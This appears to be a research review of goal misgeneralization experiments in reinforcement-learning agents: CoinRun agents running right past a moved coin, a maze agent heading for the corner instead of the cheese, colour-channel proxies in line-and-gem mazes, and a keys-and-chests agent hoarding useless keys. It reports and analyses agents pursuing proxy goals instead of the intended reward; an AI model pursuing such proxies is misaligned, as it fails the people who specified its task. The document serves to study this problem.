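A researcher who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall. Correcting the critic might not be enough, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. The mismatch between actor and critic is not evidence for context-dependent goals, though, because the actor did the same thing all 114 times.

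### Changing how the levels look

Changes in appearance are harder to use as tests of a proxy because they can destroy the agent's skills. For example, Langosco and colleagues report in their conference slides that changing the contrast of the images causes a capability failure in CoinRun.

One informal test changed the coin's position and, slightly, the look of the game. Members of the team behind the coin experiment took an agent that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had analysed in *Understanding RL Vision* and ran it in their own Procgen levels with the coin moved. The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which draws grey squares in the top left corner of the image. The Procgen version leaves them out. This agent also went to the right-hand end unless it ran into the coin by accident. An agent trained by other researchers therefore pursued the same proxy despite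 a small change in appearance, but the team gave no counts.

Larger changes are easy to make because Procgen already has settings for them. *ARROW* (2026) uses six versions of CoinRun: the ordinary game and versions without backgrounds, with fewer themes, with computer-generated artwork, with single-colour artwork, and with a camera that doesn't stay centred on the agent. But it studies how well an agent learns several tasks one after another. None of the settings moves the coin from the end, so an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin could earn the same reward in every version.

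Other later work on goal misgeneralization in CoinRun has used the original change. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), for example, investigates whether an agent can avoid the problem by asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Its agent also trains with the coin at the far right and is tested with the coin at a random location.

### The combinations that remain untested

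As of October 2026, there appears to be no published CoinRun experiment that mirrors the levels, removes the end wall from view, or deliberately combines a moved coin with a substantially different look. Shah and colleagues' invisible coin comes closest to removing the coin altogether. Several of the missing tests would separate the remaining explanations better than another random coin position:

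| Untested combination | If the proxy is "move right" | If the proxy is "reach the wall" |
|---|---|---|
| Level runs from right to left, coin halfway | Stays at the right-hand edge, where it starts | Runs left to the wall |
| Extra wall halfway that the agent can climb over, coin elsewhere | Climbs over it and continues | Stays at the extra wall |
| No end wall in view, coin halfway | Runs right as far as it can | Has no clear target |
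| New artwork, coin halfway | Runs right | Runs to the wall if it still recognizes it |
| New artwork, level runs from right to left, coin halfway | Stays at the right-hand edge | Runs left to the wall if it still recognizes it |

If the agent stayed at the right-hand edge in mirrored levels but stopped at the extra wall in ordinary ones, neither moving right nor reaching the wall would explain both results. If it collected the coin only when the wall was out of sight, that would suggest its goals depend on context. The new artwork would not distinguish the two proxies unless researchers also changed the layout, but it would show whether the agent still ignores the coin in unfamiliar scenery.

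"Reach the coin's usual place" has no column because it is difficult to test separately. The camera follows the agent, so the network can recognize that place only from its surroundings, and the wall is the most obvious landmark. Researchers would first have to find out whether the agent uses other landmarks.

The mirrored level is probably the most useful of these tests, but it needs a control, because an agent that stays at the right-hand edge might be pursuing "move right" or might be unable to play a mirrored game. Researchers could check whether the agent can move left by giving it levels in which the only route to the right begins with a short stretch to the left. They could also start it at the right-hand end of an ordinary level, where the scenery is familiar, and place the coin to its left. If the agent took the short stretch left in the first test but never went left for the coin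 in the second, its behavior would be hard to explain by a lack of skill alone.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which each agent chose between two objects in 276 kinds of maze, one for every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of the choices, then used the scores to predict the rest. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. In CoinRun, nobody has yet used a proxy inferred from one set of changes to predict behaviour across a comparable range of others.

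## Does the maze agent always head for the corner?

An agent trained with the cheese in one fixed corner heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner are less consistent. In new mazes they sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and the maze's layout partly predicts which.

The fixed-corner result comes from the first maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They also trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a larger region, and were somewhat surprised that these agents still used location as a proxy, even though it was now an imperfect one.

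### Training with cheese near the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Each network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. The network sees the whole maze at once and has no memory. Network $n$ trained with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right $n \times n$ squares, so network 1 is the fixed-corner agent. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps.

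Most of the study concerns the network with $n = 5$. The team first described this network in a blog post with the same title as the study, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). In the comments, Turner argues that the network can't have learned only "go to the corner", because a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese.

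Heading for the corner was still the right way to start in almost every training maze, because the paths to the cheese and the corner separated only inside the 5-by-5 region. The agent therefore had hardly any practice at choosing between the two from far away.

### Decision squares

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin together and may later split. Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths split the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the agent will reach the cheese whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

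The researchers drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the $n = 5$ agent once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, although it had never trained with cheese outside that region. In some of the others, it did not go to the corner either. The analysis therefore predicts whether the agent gets the cheese, which is not quite the same as predicting which of the two goals it picks.

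For the predictions, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3)}}$$

The regression started with 11 features, nearly all of them distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured along the path or in a straight line. Only three had coefficients with a stable sign when the regression was repeated on different parts of the data. Using those three, it correctly predicted whether the agent would get the cheese in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

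| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so greater distances make the agent less likely to get the cheese. Each coefficient is presumably the effect of one standard deviation of distance, because if it were the effect of one square, the agent would almost never get cheese ten squares from the corner. With the intercept of 1.355, the agent would get the cheese about 80% of the time at average distances, and about 49% of the time if the cheese were one standard deviation farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs.

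The last column understates how much the distance to the cheese matters. The two measures of that distance have a correlation of 0.886, so when the researchers drop one, the other supplies most of the same information. The distance from cheese to corner predicts only 77.3% of outcomes by itself, so the two distances to the cheese together add about five percentage points.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has context-dependent goals, since features of the maze, such as distances, predict its choices and would not if it chose a goal at random. But distances would also predict the choices of an agent with a single fixed objective that included both the cheese and the corner.

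### What an agent with two fixed rewards would do

Suppose that an agent values the cheese at $C$ and the corner at $K$, that these values never change, and that it discounts future reward by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It stands at the decision square, $a$ steps from the cheese and $b$ steps from the corner. The cheese is then worth $\gamma^a C$ and the corner $\gamma^b K$. If the agent can have only one of them, it chooses the cheese when

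$$\gamma^a C > \gamma^b K \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b - a > \frac{\ln (K/C)}{\ln (1/\gamma)}$$

If the agent can visit both, it has to compare two round trips. Going to the cheese, back to the decision square and on to the corner takes $2a + b$ steps. Visiting them in the opposite order takes $a + 2b$. The rule then depends on what the agent expects to happen at the cheese:

| What the agent expects | It goes to the cheese first if |
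|---|---|
| It can reach only one of them | $\gamma^a C > \gamma^b K$ |
| It can visit both in either order | $\gamma^a C\,(1 - \gamma^{2b}) > \gamma^b K\,(1 - \gamma^{2a})$ |
| The cheese ends the episode but the corner does not | $\gamma^a C\,(1 - \gamma^{2b}) > \gamma^b K$ |

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the middle rule is roughly $a/b < C/K$, so it depends on the ratio of the distances to the two places.

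These versions can imply different behavior in the same maze. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.999$, as in training, the cheese is 20 steps away, the corner is 30 steps away, and the corner is worth 10% more than the cheese. An agent that can have only one goes to the corner, and would do so unless the cheese were about 95 steps closer than the corner. An agent that expects to visit both goes to the cheese first. An agent that knows the cheese ends the episode goes to the corner first, because it can still get the cheese afterwards. In this maze, it would start with the cheese only if the corner were worth less than about 6% as much as the cheese. So if the agent has two fixed rewards and values the corner appreciably, it probably doesn't take into account that the cheese ends the episode.

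All three versions predict that the agent is less likely to choose the cheese when the path to it is longer, and more likely to choose it when the path to the corner is longer. Once both path lengths are known, straight-line distances should make no difference. *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, 2023) makes the same point in a more detailed analysis of the same data, and treats the straight-line effects as evidence against a simple objective of this kind. The trained policy picks its actions partly at random, so the rule can only predict tendencies.

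### How well the agent's choices fit the rule

As predicted, the agent is less likely to head for the cheese when the path to it is longer. The best evidence comes from mazes that the researchers edited by hand to lengthen this path without changing any straight-line distances. These edits reliably made the agent less likely to take the first step towards the cheese. This result is more convincing than the regression because it concerns the first step rather than whether the agent reaches the cheese. A policy that acts partly at random has more chances to go wrong on a long path, so it could reach distant cheese less often even if its tendency to head for the cheese were just as strong.

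The length of the path to the corner also has the predicted effect, although Grietzer and Turner do not interpret it this way. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is $a + b$. When they added this length to their three features, its coefficient was +1.099 and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. For a given path to the cheese, a larger $a + b$ means the corner is farther away, so an agent with two rewards would produce a positive coefficient.

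Grietzer and Turner set this feature aside because its coefficient is negative when they use it alone, and they could think of no intuitive reason for the change of sign. But when $a$ isn't held fixed, a long path from cheese to corner often means a long path to the cheese. The earlier blog post has a similar puzzle, a coefficient of +1.326 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region. The team had expected a negative coefficient because they thought an agent farther from the corner would be in a less familiar situation and so less drawn to cheese. A reader suggested that the agent tends to avoid effort, which is close to the two-reward rule.

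The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese should not matter under the rule. Mini and colleagues report that it does, and infer that being visually close to the cheese activates the goal of getting it. This would be an important result, since an agent that sees the whole maze has no need to prefer cheese that merely looks close. But the evidence is weak:

- Dropping this distance lowers the accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, the equivalent of about 37 of the 5,239 mazes.
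- In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it cost no accuracy at all.
- Its correlation with path length multiplies the variance of its coefficient by about 4.7, which makes the standard error roughly twice as large as it would otherwise be.
- The researchers found it hard to edit mazes so that only this distance changed, and the few results they got were mixed.

For a regression on six features, the paper gives this coefficient as 0.523 and the post gives it as −0.523. The paper's figure is probably a misprint, since the paper's text says the sign never changed. Grietzer and Turner say they have low confidence in this effect, and in hindsight Turner would not have presented it as a headline result.

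The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is a much bigger problem for the rule. Dropping it lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and it is almost uncorrelated with the other two features. In the regression that includes the path from cheese to corner, its coefficient of −2.181 is the largest of the four in magnitude. That regression in effect accounts for both $a$ and $b$, so the straight-line distance should have no further effect on an agent with two fixed rewards.

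Two mazes in the blog post illustrate this. In the first, the cheese is near the corner, and the mouse makes a four-square detour to get it. In the second, the cheese is far from the corner, and the mouse won't make a two-square detour. An agent that expected to reach only one of the cheese and the corner, or to visit both in either order, could make both choices only if its path to the corner was longer in the first maze. The team chose these mazes as illustrations, but the same pattern appears in their plot of how often the agent finds cheese at different positions.

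Part of the effect might come from the size of the maze. Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, and size was not among the 11 features. A linear regression is also only an approximation if the agent responds to the ratio of the two path lengths. A better test would fit each version of the rule directly to the runs and check whether adding straight-line distances or maze size improves the predictions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis.

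### Several goals, or one that depends on position?

Even if the agent does not have two fixed rewards, it could still have a single goal. Grietzer and Turner sketch one objective that might explain the two strongest effects. At every step the agent gains some value from being close to the corner, and it gains a fixed amount when it reaches the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't account for the cheese ending the episode. A trip to cheese near the corner then loses the agent little value, because it stays close to the corner throughout. Grietzer and Turner doubt that this kind of objective would fit the numbers, but say that it deserves a fair test.

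The team finds shard theory a more natural description of the network. In training, the agent got cheese only when the cheese was near the corner, and it was usually already close to the cheese when it had to decide whether to turn towards it. The pull of the cheese might therefore be strongest in mazes that resemble those situations. This would explain why the cheese matters more near the corner, which the two-reward rule can't explain. However, before the project began, Turner had proposed looking for an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese, and that effect has turned out to be the least certain of the three. The same reasoning led the team to expect the wrong sign for the effect of distance to the corner.

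The two accounts differ on whether the agent's priorities change as it moves. Choices at decision squares can't settle this, because they show only one moment in each maze. Researchers would have to follow the agent along its path and check whether it ever gives up a destination when nothing has changed except its position. The policy's action probabilities at every square of a maze contain some of this information. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the agent's priorities do change as it moves, but have not measured it.

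A reader of their post raised a different objection, that the network may be too weak for us to learn much from it, and that a more capable agent would almost always find the cheese. Turner replied that these networks reach the cheese in nearly every training episode, as does a network with only a quarter as many channels per layer. So the agent probably has the capacity for the training task. But its ability to plan a route to the cheese could still get worse when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, which would look much like a weaker goal of reaching the cheese.

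### Networks trained with other regions

The networks with $n = 1$ and $n = 2$ did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region, so Mini and colleagues left them out of the regressions. "Go to the corner" seems to describe the behaviour of these two networks well across different cheese positions. The networks with $n = 3$ or more sometimes pursued cheese outside that region, and the researchers repeated the regression for each of them on about 550 mazes.

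In all 13 networks, greater distance from the corner still made the agent less likely to pursue the cheese, with coefficients between −1.212 and −2.286. The coefficient was −1.726 even at $n = 15$, where the region covers the whole of many mazes. The coefficient for the length of the path to the cheese was also negative in every network, between −0.276 and −1.606. These two effects are therefore not peculiar to the network that the team studied most.

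The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was less consistent. It was zero for $n = 3$, 11 and 12, close to zero for $n = 10$ and 13, and positive for $n = 14$. The most negative value, −0.745, was for $n = 5$. A zero does not prove that there is no effect, since this type of regression sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and 550 mazes are not many for separating two closely related distances. But a general claim that visual closeness activates the goal would need better support from the other networks. The comparison also includes only one network for each region size, so it can't separate the effect of region size from chance differences between training runs.

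### Removing the walls

The mazes in these statistics all have walls and cheese. *Exploring Shard-Like Behavior* (2024) describes how the $n = 5$ agent behaves in an empty square with neither. The agent clearly preferred the upper right corner only when it was near another corner or an edge. In the middle of the square, its preferred directions looked arbitrary. An agent whose goal was simply to reach the upper right corner should have headed there from every position.

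The agent never trained in a maze without walls, but a lack of skill can't easily explain why it did not head for the upper right corner of the empty square. When the experimenter put cheese in that corner, the agent moved decisively towards it from a large area around it, so it had evidently kept some ability to cross open space. Its attraction to the corner may depend on having corridors to follow, in which case the proxy is closer to "follow the path that leads up and right" than to "reach the corner". The evidence is limited to maps of the agent's preferred directions in a few layouts, without counts over many mazes.

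Cheese in other positions also affected the agent strongly when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. The agent does not seem to overlook distant cheese, because a simple classifier could detect from the activity of most layers whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. This shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

### Cheese and corner inside the network

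Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, about halfway through the network, whose activity tracks the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels influence the agent's choices, they replaced that activity with values recorded in a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the cheese's position.

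This shows that the agent responds to the cheese itself rather than just finding it on the way to the corner. But an agent with two fixed rewards would also need to know where the cheese was, so the result doesn't show that the agent's goals depend on context. A reader of the blog post asked why the team treated one of these channels as part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about the cheese's location. Turner replied that he would count a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change in its motivation to seek cheese. Under that definition, the experiment can't separate the agent's beliefs from its motivations.

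*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy* (2023) describes a channel closer to the output whose activity is high when the path to the cheese leads up. In mazes like those used in training, it indicates this almost perfectly. When the cheese is elsewhere, the activity is often high because the path to the corner leads up, and the mouse usually goes up in those cases too. Altering this channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner led the mouse to find the cheese in 52% of them instead of 40%. A channel for "go right" behaved in almost the same way. At least part of the network therefore doesn't divide neatly into cheese-seeking and corner-seeking channels, since the same channels can push the mouse towards either.

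## Do agents trained in the same way acquire the same proxy?

Agents trained in the same way do not always acquire the same proxy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. When the agents were offered the same two objects, some went for one and some for the other, and most stayed skilful.

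### The yellow gem and the red line

The study began as an attempt to reproduce the second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In that experiment, an agent trained on a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time (n = 102) in mazes with randomly placed objects. This suggests that the agent had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour was consistent across several seeds in all their experiments.

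Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider this result relatively weak because the agent often couldn't see the line. The game draws each image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each maze square is only two or three pixels across, and an object may be a single coloured pixel with no discernible shape. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

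To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the two objects vanish independently and the agent has no preference, so it heads for whatever it can see. It sees only the gem in 40% of mazes and only the line in 10%. If it picks at random in the other 50%, it ends up with the gem about 65% of the time. That is well short of 89%, so the agent probably does prefer the gem, but its preference may be a good deal weaker than it appears.

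The figure also leaves out mazes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues do not mention leaving out mazes in which the gem blocked the way to the line. If they kept those, the agent would have collected some gems by accident.

### A hundred agents in a simpler maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the game in four ways:

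- Every maze is 5 by 5 squares, so both objects stay visible after the image shrinks.
- They redrew the line and the gem in identical pure colours. In the original game the two yellows differed slightly, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.
- The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other.
- Reaching either object ends the episode.

Training also became about 60 times faster, taking 40 minutes of GPU time per agent, which made it practical to train many agents. The first 100 agents each trained for 10 million steps on reaching a yellow line, then played the same 1,000 unfamiliar levels. The seed set both the network's starting weights and its training levels, so the experiment can't show which of the two causes any differences between agents.

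The researchers measured skill by average episode length. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent acting at random needs about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other.

An agent with a complete preference does not score 100% on this measure, because in such a small maze it sometimes steps on the other object by accident. To find out how often, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of levels. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for object A in a share $q$ of levels, its score for A should be about

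$$p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

A score of 65%, for example, means that the agent headed for A about two thirds of the time. A score of 50% is ambiguous, because the agent might choose at random or might always go to the nearer object, which is a consistent rule unrelated to colour or shape.

With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. With a blue line, some agents lost their skill.

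### Why a green line reverses the choice

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how the network receives an image:

1. Each image consists of three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, for red, green and blue.
2. Yellow is red plus green. A pure yellow line therefore has the value 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one.
3. During training, an agent can find the line through the red channel, the green channel or both. It earns the same reward each way, so chance differences between training runs can decide which one it uses.
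4. A red line appears only in the red channel. An agent that relies on the green channel detects the yellow gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem.
5. A green line appears only in the green channel. The same agent now detects both objects, whereas an agent that relies on the red channel detects only the gem.

On a black background, where the objects' own colours are easiest to separate, the predictions are:

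| Choice | Agent relying on the red channel | Agent relying on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects only the gem |

On this account, agents that seemed to prefer yellow often preferred whatever shows up in one color channel. But a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that cared only about brightness there should be indifferent between them. Many agents preferred the line. They probably also responded to its shape, which was the one they had trained on, so the channel explanation is incomplete even in the case it was designed for.

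Agents chose the green line over the gem much more often than they chose the red line over the gem, although the two lines should produce similar results if agents are equally likely to rely on either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference comes from the game's background textures, whose colours are not spread evenly over the three channels. If a texture is already bright in the red channel, for instance, an object is harder to pick out in that channel.

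The researchers trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more similar. The difference also disappeared with grey backgrounds, though more agents lost their skill. This is good evidence that the textures matter. But the researchers changed the background in both training and testing, so the textures might affect which channel an agent learns to use, how well it can see the objects in the test, or both.

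The study uses the agents' choices to infer which color channels they rely on. A more direct test would be to place a red line alone in a maze with a black background. The network would receive the same input as for the yellow line with its green channel removed, so an agent that relies on the green channel should wander as if the maze were empty.

### Agreement between agents and constancy within one

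An agent is constant if one proxy explains its choices across many tests. Agents agree if the same proxy explains all of them. Neither implies the other, and an average over agents can hide both. Suppose 100 agents choose a green line over a yellow gem in 50% of levels on average. They might all be indifferent, or half might always head for the line and the other half for the gem, with the first half counted as choosing the line in about 80% of levels and the second half in about 20%. In the second case, each agent is constant, but the two halves disagree.

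Agreement on one test is also weak evidence of a shared proxy. Nearly all of the first 100 agents chose the yellow gem over the red line or were indifferent, but tests with the green line showed that they had not learned the same thing. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds, which shows that the result is repeatable, but their agents could still behave differently from one another on a new pair of objects.

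To see whether individual agents are consistent, researchers have to compare the same agent's choices on different tests, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the gem is visible in the green channel and the red line is not.

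A linear regression confirmed the tendency, with differences in the first preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$, a correlation of about 0.75). The researchers had expected a closer fit. Chance explains little of the remaining 44%. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of each agent's score is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the agents' scores differ by much more than that.

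We should expect some scatter even if every agent relies on a single channel. An agent that relies on the green channel should score about 80% on both tests. An agent that relies on the red channel should choose the green line only about 20% of the time. But it detects both the gem and the red line, so its score for the gem could range from 20%, if it strongly prefers lines, to 50%, if it ignores shape. Differences in how strongly shape affects agents' choices would therefore weaken the correlation.

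The behavior of Agent-8894, named after its seed, contradicts the simple version of the explanation. It preferred the green line to the red line, which suggests that it used the green channel. But it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, although only the gem is visible in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned to detect the line shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

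A larger exception came from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so reliance on that channel would explain why an agent had no preference between them, but not why different agents had opposite preferences.

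The researchers say they can't explain this split, but another of their observations may be relevant. When choosing between a red line and a green or blue one, some of these agents chose red more than 80% of the time, so they seem to have steered around the other line, perhaps because they mistook it for a wall. An agent that avoids anything green might also avoid a yellow line, and so end up at the red gem. Its behaviour would then combine seeking one colour with avoiding another, which is harder to summarize as a single proxy.

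### 512 agents and 11 pairs of objects

For their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, so an agent can detect a white line in more ways than a yellow one. Each agent then played 1,000 levels with each of 11 pairs of objects.

One pair was a white gem, which has the exact colour of the training object, and a yellow line, which has its shape. If agents generally followed colour rather than shape, most should have chosen the gem, but only one of the 512, Agent-439, strongly preferred it while staying highly capable. So the apparent preference for colour in the original experiment depends on which colours the researchers used. A yellow line shares two of a white line's three colour channels, whereas a red line shares only one of a yellow line's two.

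Other agents stood out for different reasons:

| Agent | Behaviour | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 56 and 3824 | Do not prefer the white line to a yellow one | Ignore the blue channel |
| 2505 | No colour preference, highly capable in every test | Uses any channel |
| 9986 | No colour preference, much less capable with single-channel colours | Needs more than one channel |
| 410 | Very strong preference for blue lines, copes with a red and a green line | Favours blue but can use other channels |
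| 1278 | Very strong preference for blue lines, fails with a red and a green line | Relies on the blue channel |
| 2875 | Worse than random if both lines are single-channel, strongly attracted to purple | Needs red and blue together |

The researchers suggest the reason in the first row, and the other reasons are guesses based on the agents' behaviour. Agents 410 and 1278 show why it helps to use many pairs. A test with a blue line would suggest that they had the same proxy, and only a test without one reveals that Agent-1278 has no other proxy to pursue.

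Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for outliers by sorting the data and running several detection tools, so they were bound to find some extreme agents. But each test used 1,000 levels, so a strong preference can't be due to chance in which levels were tested. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90.

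The researchers' simplified maze may also exaggerate the differences between seeds. They acknowledge that it might not be diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

### Does each agent have one ranking?

An agent with a single, stable set of preferences should make transitive choices. If it prefers a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as Agent-8894 did, it should also prefer the green line to the gem. If it chose the gem instead, no ranking of the three objects could explain its choices. It might choose the gem if it compared some pairs by colour and others by shape.

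A stricter version of the test also uses the strength of each preference. Give each object a score $s$, and suppose that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = e^{\,s_A - s_B}$$

The odds then multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose an agent heads for the green line rather than the red one 70% of the time (odds of 2.33 to 1), and for the red line rather than the gem 60% of the time (1.5 to 1). It should head for the green line rather than the gem with odds of 2.33 × 1.5, or 3.5 to 1, which is about 78% of the time.

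In the small mazes, accidental steps would turn these three figures into measured scores of 62%, 56% and 67%. Researchers would have to correct for these steps before testing the rule. Otherwise, two full preferences, each measured at 80%, would imply a third score of 94%, which an agent could reach only by actively avoiding the other object.

Three objects are too few for a convincing test. Six of the eight possible patterns of choice between them are transitive, so an agent whose three preferences were settled by coin tosses would still appear to have a ranking 75% of the time. With six objects, that probability falls to about 2%. To show that the agent's preferences stay the same in other surroundings, researchers would also have to repeat the tests with, for example, a different background.

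Ramanauskas and Şimşek report no systematic test of transitivity, although their 11 pairs would allow some testing. For example, they compared the white line, the yellow line and the white gem in all three combinations. They mention only one cycle, in which Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. All three preferences were close to 50%, and they dismiss the cycle as almost certainly a statistical artefact. That seems right, because agents nearly indifferent between three objects should produce a cycle by chance about a quarter of the time.

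The experiment with 24 objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* includes a systematic test. Scores of this kind predicted about 90% of held-out choices, excluding near ties, so most agents' choices between objects fit a single ranking fairly well. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour in these mazes, the opposite of what the yellow gem result had suggested.

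That study trained only one agent for each sequence of training tasks, so it can't directly show whether seeds change the ranking. It does provide some indirect evidence, because it also predicted the agents' choices from their training alone. The predictions assumed that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Their error (a measure of the gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. When the colour and shape values were instead fitted to each agent's own choices, the error was 0.125.

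Knowing how an agent was trained thus gave about 89% of the improvement from knowing its individual values. This leaves limited room for seeds to matter, unless they affect preferences that don't fit the assumption. One possible reason for the difference from the earlier study is that none of the colours was a mixture like yellow or white, so agents had no choice of channels for detecting a coloured object. But the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a red line still split, even though they had no such choice either.

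## Does the keys-and-chests agent value keys for their own sake?

The keys-and-chests agent collects more keys than it can use. It may value keys for their own sake, overestimate how useful they are, or simply move towards anything that looks like a key. The published experiments change little besides the ratio of keys to chests, and all three explanations fit most of what the agent does after that change.

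### The game and the shift

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests environment in 2019, according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, one of the Procgen games. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Touching a key adds it to the agent's inventory. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

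The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, so every key can open a chest. The test mazes contain twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless. The rules and the reward stay the same.

### A proxy that is also a means

The agent can't open a chest without a key, so any competent agent has to seek keys and can go wrong only in how many it collects and when. The corner and the color yellow aren't necessary in the same way, since a mouse can get cheese that lies elsewhere without visiting the corner, and a line can be another color.

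Collecting keys also matches the training reward less closely than the other proxies do. An agent that always ran to the right would collect every coin in the CoinRun training levels, but an agent that collected keys and avoided chests would get no reward. The keys-and-chests agent must therefore have learned more than "collect keys". Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

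They suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because keys are less sparse than the reward. Opening a chest uses up a key, so early in training the agent picks up keys at least as often as it earns reward, and it always picks up a key before it can earn one. The critic probably strengthens the effect. Once it has learned that holding a key predicts reward, its value estimate rises when the agent picks one up. Picking up a key then has a positive advantage, even though it earns no reward itself.

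Reinforcement learning normally solves tasks with several stages this way, and the higher estimate was correct in training. The mistake would be to learn that keys are valuable without learning that their value depends on having a chest left to open. The agent had hardly any opportunity to learn the second part, because there was always a chest left in training.

### What the agent does with too many keys

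In the test mazes, the agent goes out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tries to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. It then spends the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe both behaviours but do not report how often each occurs.

An agent that values keys for their own sake would collect all of them. So would an agent that wants only chests but acts as if each key will open one more chest, as it did in training, or an agent that heads for any key it sees.

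The inventory icons are more informative. An agent that wants to own keys has no reason to chase the ones it already owns, so if that is this agent's goal, it must be mistaking the icons for keys in the maze. That mistake is easy to explain, because in training the agent could spend each key soon after finding it and so rarely saw many icons at once. But if the agent simply moves towards images of keys, we can explain its behavior without assuming a mistake.

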